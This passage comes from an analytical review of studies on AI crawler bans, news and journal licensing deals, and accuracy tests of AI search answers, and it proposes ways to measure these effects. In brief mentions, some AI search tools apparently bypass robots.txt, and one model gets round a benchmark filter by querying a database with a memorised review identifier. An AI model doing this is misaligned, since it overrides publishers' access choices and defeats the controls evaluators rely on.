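BuzzStream's *Do News Publishers That Block AI Crawlers Get Cited Less Often* comes to the opposite conclusion, calling it a myth that blocking prevents citations. BuzzStream, a marketing software company, searched 4 million citations from ChatGPT and three Google products for 50 leading news sites. Of the sites that blocked ChatGPT-User, 70.6% were still cited, as were 82.4% of those that blocked OAI-SearchBot.

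These figures can't support that claim. A site counts as "still cited" if it appears once, so a site that fell from 1,000 citations to one would count the same as a site that lost none. An outlet that lost half its referrals, as in the Perplexity study, would almost certainly still count as cited. The percentages also seem to include citations by Google's products, which a ban on an OpenAI crawler doesn't affect. BuzzStream didn't compare citations before and after the bans or report how often similar sites without a ban were cited.

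It also found, more convincingly, that about 70% of the ChatGPT citations it counted for these news sites, some 3,900, went to sites that block ChatGPT's search or user crawlers. ChatGPT often works from titles and snippets, and some of its results come from Google, so it can cite a page that its own crawlers never fetched. Licensing deals could account for more of these citations. If ChatGPT is citing some blocked outlets from titles and snippets, those outlets stay in the citations while the system has access to less of what they wrote. A count of citations would miss that loss, but a test of accuracy might detect it.

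Content can also reach an answer through another site. The Columbia Journalism Review tested eight AI search tools and found that several seemed to bypass robots.txt and that some cited syndicated or copied versions of articles. When an AI system cites a portal that republished a newspaper's story, the newspaper no longer appears in the citations, but the answer still uses its reporting. A study based on outlet ratings would record a change of source and perhaps a drop in quality, although the user read the same facts.

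Publishers may care more about visits than about citations. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that large publishers had about 7% fewer weekly visits in the six weeks after they began blocking AI crawlers. Fewer automated visits could have explained this, so the researchers checked a panel that records only human browsing. The drop there was about the same size, but the panel is small and the estimate imprecise.

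Blocking seems unlikely to have reduced traffic so much at the time, because the data end in May 2024, when AI systems sent news sites very few visits. Zhao and Berman suggest that the publishers lost exposure because chatbots stopped mentioning their names, but that seems like a large effect for six weeks. The pattern in later work by Lin, which Liu summarizes, makes more sense. News sites slipped in traffic rankings after blocking OpenAI's search crawler but not after blocking its training crawler. If search bans do reduce publishers' traffic, some publishers will probably lift them, as a few in Zhao and Berman's sample did in 2024, and the pool of accessible sources would recover without any action by AI companies.

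### Testing what replaces a missing outlet

None of these studies followed a question from the outlet that an AI system used to cite to the source it cited after a ban. Anyone with regular access to a system can do this. The tester writes a few hundred questions about recent local and national news, puts them to the system every week, and saves each answer with its citations. The tester also checks the robots.txt files of the cited outlets weekly. When an outlet adds an access ban, the tester picks out the questions for which the system had been citing it and sorts the new citations into four groups:

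- a copy of the same article on another site;
- another outlet's report of the same facts;
- a source that covers the subject but lacks those facts;
- no source on the subject at all.

In the Alder Street example, suppose the system cited the local newspaper's investigation before the ban. If it later cites a regional site that repeats the 9% fall in takings, the user loses little except the link to the original work. If it cites the cycling campaign's blog post instead, the user loses the only sales figure in the answer. Outlet ratings probably wouldn't distinguish these cases, because MBFC is unlikely to rate a small regional site or a campaign's blog.

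AI systems change their citations from week to week even when outlets change nothing, so the tester needs to compare the results with those for questions that relied on outlets without a ban. If the system drops 80% of its citations to the banning outlet and 30% of its citations to the other outlets over the same weeks, the ban accounts for roughly 50 percentage points of the loss.

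## Checking what a licensing deal changes

An access ban removes an outlet from the sources a system can access, and a licensing deal can restore it, depending on the terms. The news agency's deal in the Alder Street example covered only training, so it did not make the agency's reporting available for an answer about the shops.

### What to ask about a deal

AI companies rarely publish their contracts, so a developer or tester usually has to rely on press releases. Seven questions cover most of what matters for citations:

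- Does the deal cover training, answers or both? Axel Springer, the German publisher of *Bild* and *Welt*, agreed to both, according to OpenAI's *Partnership with Axel Springer to deepen beneficial use of AI in journalism* (2023).
- Does it include the archive or only new articles? OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) lists current and archived material from newspapers such as *The Wall Street Journal*, but nothing from News Corp's other businesses.
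- How much text does the system receive, and how much may it show? The two can differ, because a system may read a whole article but have permission to show only a summary. Axel Springer lets ChatGPT summarize selected articles, including some behind a paywall.
- Must the answer credit the publisher and link to the article? OpenAI (2025) promised both when it signed a deal with *The Guardian*'s owner.
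- Which products does it cover? A deal for a chatbot may not extend to the programming interface (API) that developers use.
- Is it exclusive? An exclusive deal would shut out other companies' systems.
- When does it end, and what happens to stored copies afterwards?

### The market at the end of 2026

Rob Kelly, a podcaster who once ran a magazine publisher's licensing business, has logged 99 AI licensing deals. According to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), the vast majority of those announced in 2024 included training, while roughly 40 to 50% of deals now emphasize it. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since a deal can include training without emphasizing it.

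Recent announcements fit the trend. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI announced a deal with the publisher of *Le Figaro* covering summaries and excerpts of new and archived articles, with links. The announcement doesn't mention training. Two days earlier, OpenAI announced a deal with the media division of the luxury group LVMH to make its journalism "more accessible through ChatGPT". That phrase leaves most of the seven questions unanswered.

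Older deals are now coming up for renewal. News Corp's runs for five years and is worth $250 million, according to The Media Copilot. Future, which publishes *PC Gamer* and GamesRadar+, signed with OpenAI in 2024 and renewed in December 2026 (Kerr, 2026, *GamesRadar+, PC Gamer, and Edge owner Future renews OpenAI partnership*). If a deal lapses, a system may lose access to the publisher's articles without any visible change on the publisher's website, so a tester should record when each deal ends.

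Google's terms are vaguer. Its announcement of 15 October 2026, *400 publications are now partnering with us on our News AI pilot*, describes the growth of a program begun the previous December. BNN Bloomberg's *CNN, Axios and other publishers join Google’s AI news program* (2026) reports that Google pays these publishers for "enhanced content rights" and promises clear attribution and direct links. The features Google has described are in Google News and include AI overviews of articles on the publications' pages there, according to its *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships*.

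CNN (2026) calls its agreement with Google a multi-year partnership. Sicurella (2026), in *CNN signs AI partnership with Google to license its content*, adds that it is unclear which Google products will use CNN's journalism, so the deal may not make CNN more prominent in AI Overviews. CNN also has a deal with Meta and is suing Perplexity, which means the same CNN article can be licensed content in one AI system and the subject of a lawsuit in another.

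Smaller developers can't easily negotiate with hundreds of publishers, a problem that marketplaces are meant to solve. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds* that Microsoft has built one that brokers deals between publishers and developers. It is too early to say how well such schemes work. Kelly told The Media Copilot that, as far as he knew, the licensing company ProRata had yet to pay its publishers.

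### Medical journals and OpenEvidence

Deals for medical journals tend to be more specific. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, an AI search service for doctors, announced that the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine* would supply everything the journal and four sister titles had published since 1990 (OpenEvidence, 2025). EMARKETER's *OpenEvidence strikes content partnership deal with JAMA* reports a similar agreement for the full text of the American Medical Association's 13 journals.

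Wiley followed in 2026 with an OpenEvidence agreement. According to R&D World, it covers over 400 titles, including Cochrane's database of systematic reviews, and Wiley will update the content regularly. The deal also includes Cochrane Clinical Answers, which Cochrane says translates complex research into practical insights.

These deals do for every user of OpenEvidence roughly what the Manchester library login did for the coding agents in the Spanish plume experiment. But a 1985 trial in the *New England Journal* falls outside the agreement, even if later treatment guidelines still depend on it. Not all the deals are exclusive. Abridge (2026), whose software documents doctors' conversations with patients, announced its own agreements with the publishers of the *New England Journal* and *JAMA* in April 2026.

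A tester can check whether an AI system's answers draw on licensed full text by asking for details from the body of an article, such as the number of patients who stopped taking a drug because of nausea. The details must not appear in the abstract or any free source, because the system could find them there without the deal.

### Do licensed publishers get more citations?

The largest comparison so far is OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026). It matched 129.3 million citations that seven AI systems made in June 2026 with 91 licensing deals covering 314 publisher websites. For each group of publishers, it divided the number of citations by the number of news pages cited at least once.

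| Publishers | Where cited | Citations per cited page, compared with unlicensed publishers |
|---|---|---|
| All with an OpenAI deal | ChatGPT | 48% more (10.2 against 6.9) |
| All with an OpenAI deal | All seven systems | 46% more (10.7 against 7.3) |
| Those with only an OpenAI deal | ChatGPT | 112% more |
| Those with only an OpenAI deal | Other systems | 45% more |

The headline 48% figure is weak evidence that the deals matter. ChatGPT supplied 57.9% of the OpenAI partners' citations and 32.4% of the unlicensed publishers', so the averages imply that the partners' advantage on the other six systems combined was also around 50%. A contract with OpenAI can't explain why Perplexity or Microsoft Copilot would cite a publisher more often. On Copilot, each group of publishers that had signed with OpenAI, Amazon, Meta or Perplexity received 61 to 85% more citations per page than unlicensed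 publishers. OtterlyAI and PressRanger attribute this to the licensed publishers' size.

Publishers that signed only with OpenAI had a much bigger advantage over unlicensed publishers on ChatGPT than elsewhere, as we would expect if the deal had a real effect. But they may already have been unusually popular on ChatGPT before they signed, and one month of data can't rule that out. Publishers that signed only with Google had no such extra advantage on Google's AI, and those that signed only with Perplexity had a small one on Perplexity, of six percentage points. The Google result is unsurprising if Google's payments are mainly for Google News.

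Counting citations per cited page can make a deal that widened access to an archive look harmful, because the average can fall while the total rises. Suppose a publisher has 100 cited pages with ten citations each, and a deal then brings another 100 of its pages into answers, with two citations each. The publisher's total rises from 1,000 to 1,200, but its average falls from ten to six.

The results also provide little evidence about ordinary news coverage. Best-of lists, buying guides and product reviews accounted for 58.8% of the licensed publishers' citations, and dated news articles for 5.1%. A developer can't tell from a citation advantage for software reviews whether a deal would help with a question about Alder Street.

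Resoneo's *What ChatGPT pulls, what it shows, what it cites* (2026) seems to contradict the idea of a premium. The consultancy, which captured the ChatGPT answers discussed earlier, found hundreds of outlets without a deal in OpenAI's own index. ChatGPT received their pages in the same format and at the same length as pages from OpenAI's partners, and they were just as fresh. The search specialist Suganthan Mohanadasan had written in June that the index "looks like a licensed tier". He withdrew the claim in July, according to Search Engine Journal, after a reader in Italy sent him captures showing small Italian sites coming through the same index.

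Both findings can be true, because Resoneo examined how pages reach the model, while OtterlyAI and PressRanger counted the resulting citations. Suppose two pages have equally long snippets and ChatGPT cites each of them 5% of the times it retrieves them. If it retrieves the better-known site's page for 300 questions and the other for 200, they will get 15 and 10 citations, so the better-known site gets 50% more without any special treatment. A deal might also put more of a publisher's articles into the index, or raise their ranking, without changing the snippets. As Search Engine Journal points out, Resoneo didn't test whether deals lead to more citations.

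Resoneo did find signs that deals have some effect. Partners can send articles straight to OpenAI, which makes them available before any crawler has visited. The API also sets a word limit on how much of each source an answer may paraphrase. The default is 200 words, but 11 domains, all belonging to known partners such as *Le Monde* and *The Wall Street Journal*, have a limit of 100. If these limits come from the contracts, as Resoneo suspects, a deal can reduce how much of an article users see. *The Guardian* has a limit of only 25 words, although its deal promises "extended summaries" in ChatGPT. Resoneo can't explain the 25-word limit, which applies to some outlets with deals and some without.

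All three companies sell services related to these findings. OtterlyAI monitors how often AI systems mention brands, PressRanger helps public relations teams pitch stories to journalists, and Resoneo advises on search. Resoneo's work is easier to check because the company gives away the browser extension it used. OtterlyAI and PressRanger say they confirmed the ChatGPT result against unlicensed publishers with similar citation totals, but Abu-Fadel notes that they haven't published how they chose those publishers. Matching on citation totals is also questionable if the deals themselves raise those totals.

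### One publisher, two interfaces

*ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, by Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues at the University of Hamburg and the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, examines the same problem by comparing ChatGPT's website with OpenAI's API. Over five weeks, the researchers collected more than 24,000 answers to news questions in German-speaking countries. Some prompts were ordinary requests for news, and others asked for a wide range of sources.

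The Decoder reports that Axel Springer's *Welt* and *Bild* supplied about 13% of the references on the website but only 2% in the API. *Welt* was the most-cited source on the website but ranked 61st in the API, while *Bild* ranked fifth on the website and 158th in the API.

The website favored well-known German outlets in general, so Axel Springer's deal may not explain the gap. Public broadcasters, which don't appear to have a deal with OpenAI, made up 34.6% of sources on the website and 12.2% in the API. The API relied more on Wikipedia and obscure specialist sites.

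The broadcasters' share was 2.8 times as large on the website as in the API, which gives a rough baseline for comparison. If Axel Springer's titles had gained in the same proportion, they would have had just under 6% of the website's references instead of 13%. Axel Springer's prominence therefore depends heavily on the interface. The remaining seven points may come from the deal or from some other difference between the two products, which can use different models, instructions and search engines.

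In Resoneo's captures, ChatGPT's app retrieved Reuters more often than any other news site, with 120 appearances, but ten API requests aimed specifically at Reuters returned nothing from it. Resoneo concludes that some news reaches the app through a direct feed that the API doesn't have. If so, a developer who tests a deal's effects through the API may be testing a product that the deal doesn't cover.

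### Separating the deal from the publisher's fame

AI companies mostly sign deals with publishers that are already prominent. Other websites link to these publishers more often, which helps their pages rank well in search. They also cover more subjects, so they have a suitable page for more questions, and their names appear often in models' training data. Abu-Fadel mentions an analysis of TollBit data in which publishers with OpenAI deals had roughly seven times the ChatGPT clickthrough rate of those without, but readers' familiarity with the publishers' names could explain much of that difference.

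BuzzStream's *Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?* supports the same point with its own citation data. OpenAI's partners received 28.5% of ChatGPT's news citations, but they also made up seven of the ten most-cited news sites in a sample that included Google's products. That ranking needs some caution because it is hard to reconcile with BuzzStream's finding that partners of either company received only about 3% of all news citations. The Associated Press supplies Google with a live news feed for the Gemini app, yet it appeared in none of BuzzStream's Gemini results. BuzzStream's explanation is that most deals are for training, but the Axel Springer and News Corp deals explicitly cover answers.

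Comparing citations before and after a deal could separate the two effects, because a publisher's fame hardly changes in the month it signs. The tester can put the weekly questions from the test of bans to several AI systems and record the share of answers that cite each outlet. When an outlet signs with OpenAI, the tester compares the change in its share on ChatGPT with the changes over the same weeks for unlicensed outlets on ChatGPT and for the same outlet on systems it has no new deal with. The numbers below are invented.

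| Share of answers citing the outlet | Before the deal | After the deal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New partner, on ChatGPT | 12% | 18% | +6 points |
| Average unlicensed outlet, on ChatGPT | 8% | 10% | +2 points |
| New partner, on other systems | 12% | 15% | +3 points |
| Average unlicensed outlet, on other systems | 8% | 10% | +2 points |

After the deal, the gap on ChatGPT was eight points, 18% against 10%. Four of those points were there before the outlet signed, so fame or some other lasting difference explains them. The gap widened by the other four points after the deal, but it also widened by one point on systems that had no part in the deal, perhaps because the outlet broke a big story. The estimated effect of the deal is therefore three points.

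As with bans, the tester needs the comparison outlets in order to account for changes in the AI system itself, and should check that those outlets and the partner followed similar trends before the deal. OtterlyAI and PressRanger note that ChatGPT's citation behavior changed on 8 August 2026, and a publisher that signed that week could easily have been credited or blamed for the change.

Timing is the main practical difficulty. Companies announce deals without warning, so the tester has to start collecting answers before knowing who will sign. One solution is to track about 50 outlets that seem likely to sign. Firms that already monitor AI answers have an easier job, and any that recorded ChatGPT's answers to French news questions through the autumn of 2026 could study the *Le Figaro* deal now. Articles may not start to reach the system until weeks after the announcement, so the tester should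 leave out answers from the weeks in between.

Publishers may also lift a ban on OpenAI's crawlers when they sign. The comparison would then measure the combined effect of the deal and the lifted ban. That is enough for a publisher deciding whether to sign, but a researcher who wants to know whether OpenAI favors its partners needs to separate the two. Checking robots.txt every week would at least show which publishers lifted a ban when they signed. Expired deals provide another test, since citations should fall after a deal ends if the deal was responsible for them.

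If partners' articles reach OpenAI through a feed, ChatGPT may cite them sooner after publication, a benefit that a count of citations would not show. A tester can test this by asking ChatGPT about stories that are one hour, six hours and a day old, from partners and from similar outlets without a deal. A deal might make a large difference in the first hour and none by the next day.

### Does the credit go to the right article?

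Most of the announced news deals promise attribution, but they don't guarantee that the model will attribute correctly. In 2024 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave ChatGPT 200 quotations from 20 publishers and asked it to identify their sources. ChatGPT was partly or entirely wrong 153 times. Abu-Fadel notes that it misattributed articles and invented sources even for publishers with licensing deals. In the center's 2025 test of eight AI search tools, ChatGPT correctly identified only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, whose owner, Hearst, has a deal with OpenAI.

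These tests are old by the standards of AI products, and current systems would probably do better. Identifying the source of a bare quotation is also harder than citing a page the system has just retrieved. With ten excerpts per publisher, the tests can't establish whether partners fare better or worse than other publishers, but they do show that a deal doesn't guarantee correct credit.

The test is easy to repeat. A tester could take 20 recent articles from each of ten partners and ten similar outlets without a deal, ask the system a question that only that article answers for each one, and record whether it names the right publisher and links to the right page. Wrong links also distort the citation counts described above. If ChatGPT links to a news portal's copy of a partner's article, the deal appears to have had no effect.

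## Testing whether answers become less accurate

An AI system that loses a source to a ban, a paywall or an expired deal gives worse answers only if it has no equivalent source. Testers have to score the answers to find out, because counts of citations and visits can't show whether the system has an equivalent.

### Changing only the corpus

The paired access test works for answers as well as for lists of papers. One run searches the full corpus, and the other searches a copy without the restricted sources. The tester then splits each answer into single claims and calculates three scores:

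- correctness, the share of claims that agree with a reference answer from someone who has all the evidence;
- completeness, the share of the reference answer's facts that the system's answer includes;
- support, the share of claims that the cited sources back up.

Suppose someone asks, two years after the closure, whether spending in Alder Street's shops is still lower than before. This time the system can read the local newspaper and the university preprint, but not the journal article, which covers both years and reports a full recovery. The preprint dates from the end of the first year and reports that spending was 6% lower than before the closure. The system answers that spending is 6% lower, that takings at 20 shops fell by 9% in the first year, and that footfall rose by 12%. Each claim matches its source, but the answer misses the recovery.

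| | Without the journal article | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that the cited source supports | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Correct claims | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Reference facts included (the fall, the recovery) | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Direct answer to the question | Wrong | Right |

Checking the claims only against their citations would give both answers a perfect score. The correctness score also understates the damage, because the only wrong claim is the one that answers the user's question. Scoring the direct answer separately helps, as does counting refusals separately from errors, since a system that reports finding nothing does less harm than one that gives an outdated figure.

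A third run can show whether a substitute would work. If the tester adds a free press release that reports the recovery and the answer becomes correct, the system didn't need the journal. But a substitute that contains the same fact may not work as well. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) tested small models on fictional material, so the models could hardly answer from memory. Although every document contained the information needed, the models got 70 to 85% of answers right from encyclopedia-style documents and only 37 to 62% from social media posts.

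The measured drop in accuracy depends largely on which questions the test uses. If every question depends on a restricted source, the test measures the worst case. Suppose accuracy falls by 50 percentage points on such questions, but only 4% of users' questions depend on those sources. Overall accuracy then falls by only 2 points (0.04 × 50), although the loss matters a great deal to the people who asked those questions.

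### SILO and the limits of prediction scores

In an early experiment, described in *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) kept restricted text out of a model's training and put it in a store that the model could search. They trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model on public-domain text and material under permissive software licenses. About 86% of this was computer code and legal text. They compared the model with Pythia, a conventionally trained model of similar size, on eight kinds of text, including news, books and emails.

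The comparison used perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token. A perplexity of 19 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 19 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Model | Average perplexity | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| SILO without the store | 19.0 | |
| SILO with passage retrieval | 16.9 | 27% |
| SILO with token-by-token lookup | 12.0 | 91% |
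| Pythia | 11.3 | |

Token-by-token lookup finds text in the store that resembles the current text, checks which token followed it, and blends the result with the model's own prediction. Passage retrieval adds the best-matching passage to the start of the model's input. Current AI search works more like passage retrieval, so the 27% figure is more relevant. The conditions were also favorable, because each test's store held the same kind of text as the test.

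Perplexity is a poor guide to factual accuracy because it gives the decisive figure in an article no more weight than any other token. For example, a passage might have 100 tokens, one of which is the number that answers the question. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10. A second model gives the number a probability of 1 in 1,000 and each of the other 99 tokens a probability of 1 in 9. The second model has a lower, and therefore better, perplexity of about 9.4, but it is 100 times less likely to produce the right number.

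Min and colleagues also tried ten classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. The store raised SILO's average score from 57.0 to 71.1, slightly above Pythia's 70.8. These tasks don't measure factual accuracy either.

### Removing the source paper

Munin, a research assistant that scientists run on their own computers, similarly separates its model from a private store, which can hold licensed articles and unpublished drafts. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) tested it in *MuninAI* with one of the cleanest corpus changes so far. They asked 50 questions, each answered in a single paper, first with the full store and then with a copy that lacked the 49 source papers. They also blocked web access so that the system couldn't find the papers elsewhere.

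Munin answered 40 to 64% of the questions correctly with the papers, depending on which of three models it used, and about 4% without them. Most of the drop in accuracy came from refusals. Without the papers, two of the models declined to answer about nine in ten of the questions they had answered correctly with them, and the third declined about eight in ten.

This is close to the largest effect a missing source can have, because the team chose questions that depended on one paper and removed the obvious substitutes. The refusal rate was also high because Munin's reading component must find a supporting sentence before answering. A system without that rule might guess more often.

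The experiment also shows how easily such a test can go wrong. After designing the test, the team added a second index containing passages from the papers, and until they noticed, the system could still reach the removed papers through it. Results also vary at random. On a larger set of 199 questions, two identical runs of a model without the store differed by 3.5 percentage points, so a tester should repeat at least one run unchanged before giving much weight to a small difference.

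### Removing the finished review

In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on the open web. They wrote health questions based on 268 Cochrane reviews published after the models' training data ended. Each system searched the web twice, once freely and once through a filter that hid the Cochrane reviews, pages mentioning Cochrane, and search results newer than the review in question.

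The correctness score multiplies the share of an answer's claims that the review supports by the share that the review doesn't contradict. If the review supports six of ten claims and contradicts one, the score is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Completeness is the share of the review's conclusions that the answer covers. The table reports the harmonic mean of the two scores, 2 × correctness × completeness ÷ (correctness + completeness), averaged over the questions.

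| System | Reviews reachable | Reviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-deep-research | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| Perplexity sonar-reasoning-pro | 0.392 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.213 | 0.194 |

Every system did worse without the reviews, and the best one had the second-largest drop. Jung and colleagues treat the difference as a kind of cheating, since a system that finds the review can copy its conclusion. For a developer deciding whether to license Cochrane's reviews, the difference also estimates how much the reviews help. Access to most of the underlying studies did not change, so the difference measures the value of a finished synthesis. It somewhat overstates the loss from one missing review, because the filter also hid other Cochrane material and later work.

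Newer models perform better. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 with the reviews hidden, higher than every earlier system. The filter that hides the reviews also needs updating as models improve, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro bypassed it by querying a biomedical database with a review's identifier, which it had memorized.

Access to sources isn't enough to make answers accurate. The researchers read 20 logs closely and found errors in combining the evidence, such as invented effect sizes, in 18 of them and errors in finding or choosing sources in six. OpenEvidence, the licensed service for doctors, scored 0.522, higher than the systems in the table. Even so, 50.8% of its conclusions contained at least one claim that contradicted the Cochrane review, although it could access the reviews. The scoring is strict, since a true claim that the review doesn't mention earns no credit, but that can't explain the contradictions.

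### Full text against abstracts

A paywall usually leaves the abstract visible, so its effect on accuracy often depends on how much the rest of the paper adds. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) turned the findings of 100 Cochrane reviews into 284 questions for *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* Each question asks whether a treatment made an outcome higher, lower or no different, and the other possible answers are that the effect is uncertain or the data are insufficient. The researchers gave 24 models the studies behind each finding, so the models didn't have to search. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviews 62.4% of the time.

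The researchers then compared full text, where they had it, with abstracts alone. The strongest models usually did better with full text. DeepSeek R1's accuracy rose by 4.8%, or about 14 questions if the figure is in percentage points. Most of the weakest models did better with abstracts, including HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, a medical model, which improved by 24.8%.

Long inputs are the most likely reason. Accuracy fell as the studies for a question grew longer, except among models with more than 100 billion parameters. HuatuoGPT could take in only about 16,000 tokens at once. When papers exceeded a model's limit, the researchers fed them in piece by piece and asked the model to revise its answer after each piece, which gives a weak model more chances to make mistakes. HuatuoGPT also failed to answer in the required format more than 40% of the time, and the researchers counted those answers as wrong.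 Some of its improvement may come from following the format better when the input was short.

The 4.8% probably understates how much full text helps a strong model. The researchers had full text for only 114 of the 329 studies, so most of the material was the same in both runs. They also dropped the questions for which a paywall matters, the ones that the available text couldn't answer. Most often, the abstracts left out the outcome or gave too little detail about it.

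Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison on 2026 models. The closest recent test is *Affinage* (2026), which used AI to summarize what the literature reports about individual genes. Reading full papers produced 1,075 findings, 16.2% more than the 925 from reading abstracts. But an AI judge rated the summaries about equal, with 20 wins for full text, 24 losses and 33 ties, so a tester who relied on overall ratings would have missed the gain in completeness. The project obtained only about 46% of the papers in full, partly because of paywalls, so its full-text run was incomplete too.

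*Abstracts or full text?* (2026) found that models wrote better plain-language summaries from abstracts than from whole papers. A short summary covers much the same ground as an abstract, so this result is not very surprising. It provides little evidence about questions whose answers are in a table or a methods section.

The benefit of full text is clearer when a system still has to find the paper. *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026) tested searches for the papers behind particular claims about the slime mold *Dictyostelium*. When a paper's abstract lacked the evidence, adding passages from full texts improved 46.6% of the searches and worsened 8.0%. Without those passages, one paper ranked 54th because its abstract left out the specific result. The library-login experiment, in which most target articles mentioned the search phrase only in passing, also suggests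 that full text helps systems find papers.

### When costlier sources add little

*When Knowledge Is Not Free* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave each source a price and let a system spend up to a fixed budget on each question. The system could read at most 30 passages, so a larger budget mostly replaced cheap passages with expensive ones. Across 50 combinations of model, question set and rule for choosing passages, the score never rose steadily with the budget, and the largest budget gave the best score in only ten. One combination, with medical textbooks as the expensive sources, scored 84 on a medical test with a budget of 5 and 79 with a budget of 30.

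These results are weak evidence about real paywalls. Both models had only 8 billion parameters. Another model guessed which websites were expensive, and the researchers assigned prices to the less common sites at random. The general questions also had answers in Wikipedia and other free sources. Still, the experiment is a useful warning against judging a corpus by what it cost.

Better coverage may also fail to improve the answers. In *GPBam* (2026), a test that uses German public-law exams, adding Bavarian statutes to the corpus helped systems retrieve more of the law they needed but didn't consistently improve their essays. So a developer should score the answers as well as the search results before paying for more material.

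### News, where substitutes are common

The best recent evaluation of news answers is *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026). Over two weeks in February 2026, the researchers generated 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC articles in six languages and put them all to six AI systems with web search. Four systems answered more than 90% correctly, led by Gemini 3 Flash at 95.6%. GPT-5 scored 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. In a one-day check, scores fell by 16 to 17 points when the systems had to answer without multiple-choice options. The study didn't vary which publishers the systems could reach, so its results are only indirect evidence of how restrictions affect accuracy.

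The BBC restricts AI companies' access, and three of the systems almost never cited it. Two of those, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, still answered 90.4% and 85.0% of questions correctly, so other sources must have had most of the facts. The third, GPT-4o mini, scored low, but that may just reflect its age and size. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and scored 95.0%, but it differs from the others in too many ways to attribute its lead to the BBC. BBC stories are also easier to replace than some other reporting because many outlets cover the same events, while a local paper's own investigation may have no substitute.

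On the US and Canadian questions, the researchers also switched off web search, and accuracy fell by 31 to 46 points. This test isolates the effect of access, but it removes the entire web at once, so it can't show how much accuracy would fall if only one publisher were missing.

Systems that cited sources more often weren't reliably more accurate. The rank correlation between citation rate and accuracy was 0.31, with a p-value of 0.54. With only six systems, the test could have detected only a very strong relationship, so the result doesn't rule out a relationship. Still, citing often doesn't guarantee accuracy, since GPT-5 cited something in 97.8% of its answers and ranked fifth in accuracy.

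Every system did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9 to 91.3% in the other five languages. Systems often answered from an English page on the same subject that gave different details. For example, one BBC Hindi article gave Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, while English-language reports gave it as 10 to 12%. An answer with the higher figure would match its source and still count as wrong, much like the Alder Street answer that relied on the preprint.

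The study does not show that access restrictions caused the Hindi gap. Suzgun and colleagues suspect that search systems index Hindi pages poorly. They add that the BBC's Hindi service covers more local stories, which are harder in every language, and that their servers were in the United States, which may have favored English results.

### What a decisive source can add

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured how supplying the decisive source affected accuracy. They asked 15 models to predict the verdicts of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, on more than 6,000 claims. They scored the models with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each of PolitiFact's six verdicts equal weight. Standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 from memory. When the models could draw on a searchable collection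 of summaries of PolitiFact's articles, scores rose by 233% on average, and GPT-4o reached 0.90.

Each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so a model that received the right summary could copy the answer. The increase therefore shows how much a source containing the answer helps, not that curated material improves a model's judgment. It also doesn't measure the effect of licensing, because PolitiFact's articles were on the open web. Web search still brought only moderate gains, probably because the models failed to find or use the articles, and a licensing deal wouldn't necessarily fix that.

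### Credible sources and unsupported claims

Google's AI Overviews draw on fairly credible sites, which might suggest that licensing restrictions have done little damage. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. They rated the credibility of websites from 0 to 1, using a measure that combines several sets of expert and public ratings. Sites cited in the overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for all links on the first page of results.

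The advantage disappears near the top of the page. The next table compares links within the same searches, so its averages differ slightly from the overall ones.

| First-page links included | Sites cited in overviews | First-page links |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

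About half of first-page links went to platforms such as YouTube and Facebook, compared with 14% of the overviews' citations. The overviews therefore look much better than the full page but slightly worse than the few links readers see first.

The audit didn't vary access, so it can't show which sites the overviews would have cited if more publishers had been available. The finding that AI systems send readers to more factual outlets than ordinary search does has the same limit. At the time, publishers could keep their pages out of overviews only with controls that also affected their ordinary search results, and any that did so may be missing from the data. Fewer than 1% of the cited pages had a paywall. This is consistent with overviews leaving out paywalled work, but half of the searches were about sports, for which few people need a paywalled source.

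Credible sources didn't ensure accurate summaries either. Xu and colleagues split the overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of them, largely regardless of how credible the sites were. The true rate may be as low as 5.3%, because the researchers couldn't read the cited social media pages. A claim that matches its source can still be wrong, and this study didn't test for that. Jung and colleagues did check correctness on the health questions discussed above, and found that 56.3% of Google's overviews contained at least one claim that contradicted the Cochrane review.

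Google's newer opt-out setting makes a better test possible. A tester could write questions based on a publisher's articles while overviews still cite them. The tester would then score the overviews for correctness and completeness before and after the publisher opts out, using a similar publisher that stays in as a comparison. Few sites have opted out, so the tester would probably have to persuade a publisher to do so for a few weeks.

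## Testing whether viewpoints go missing

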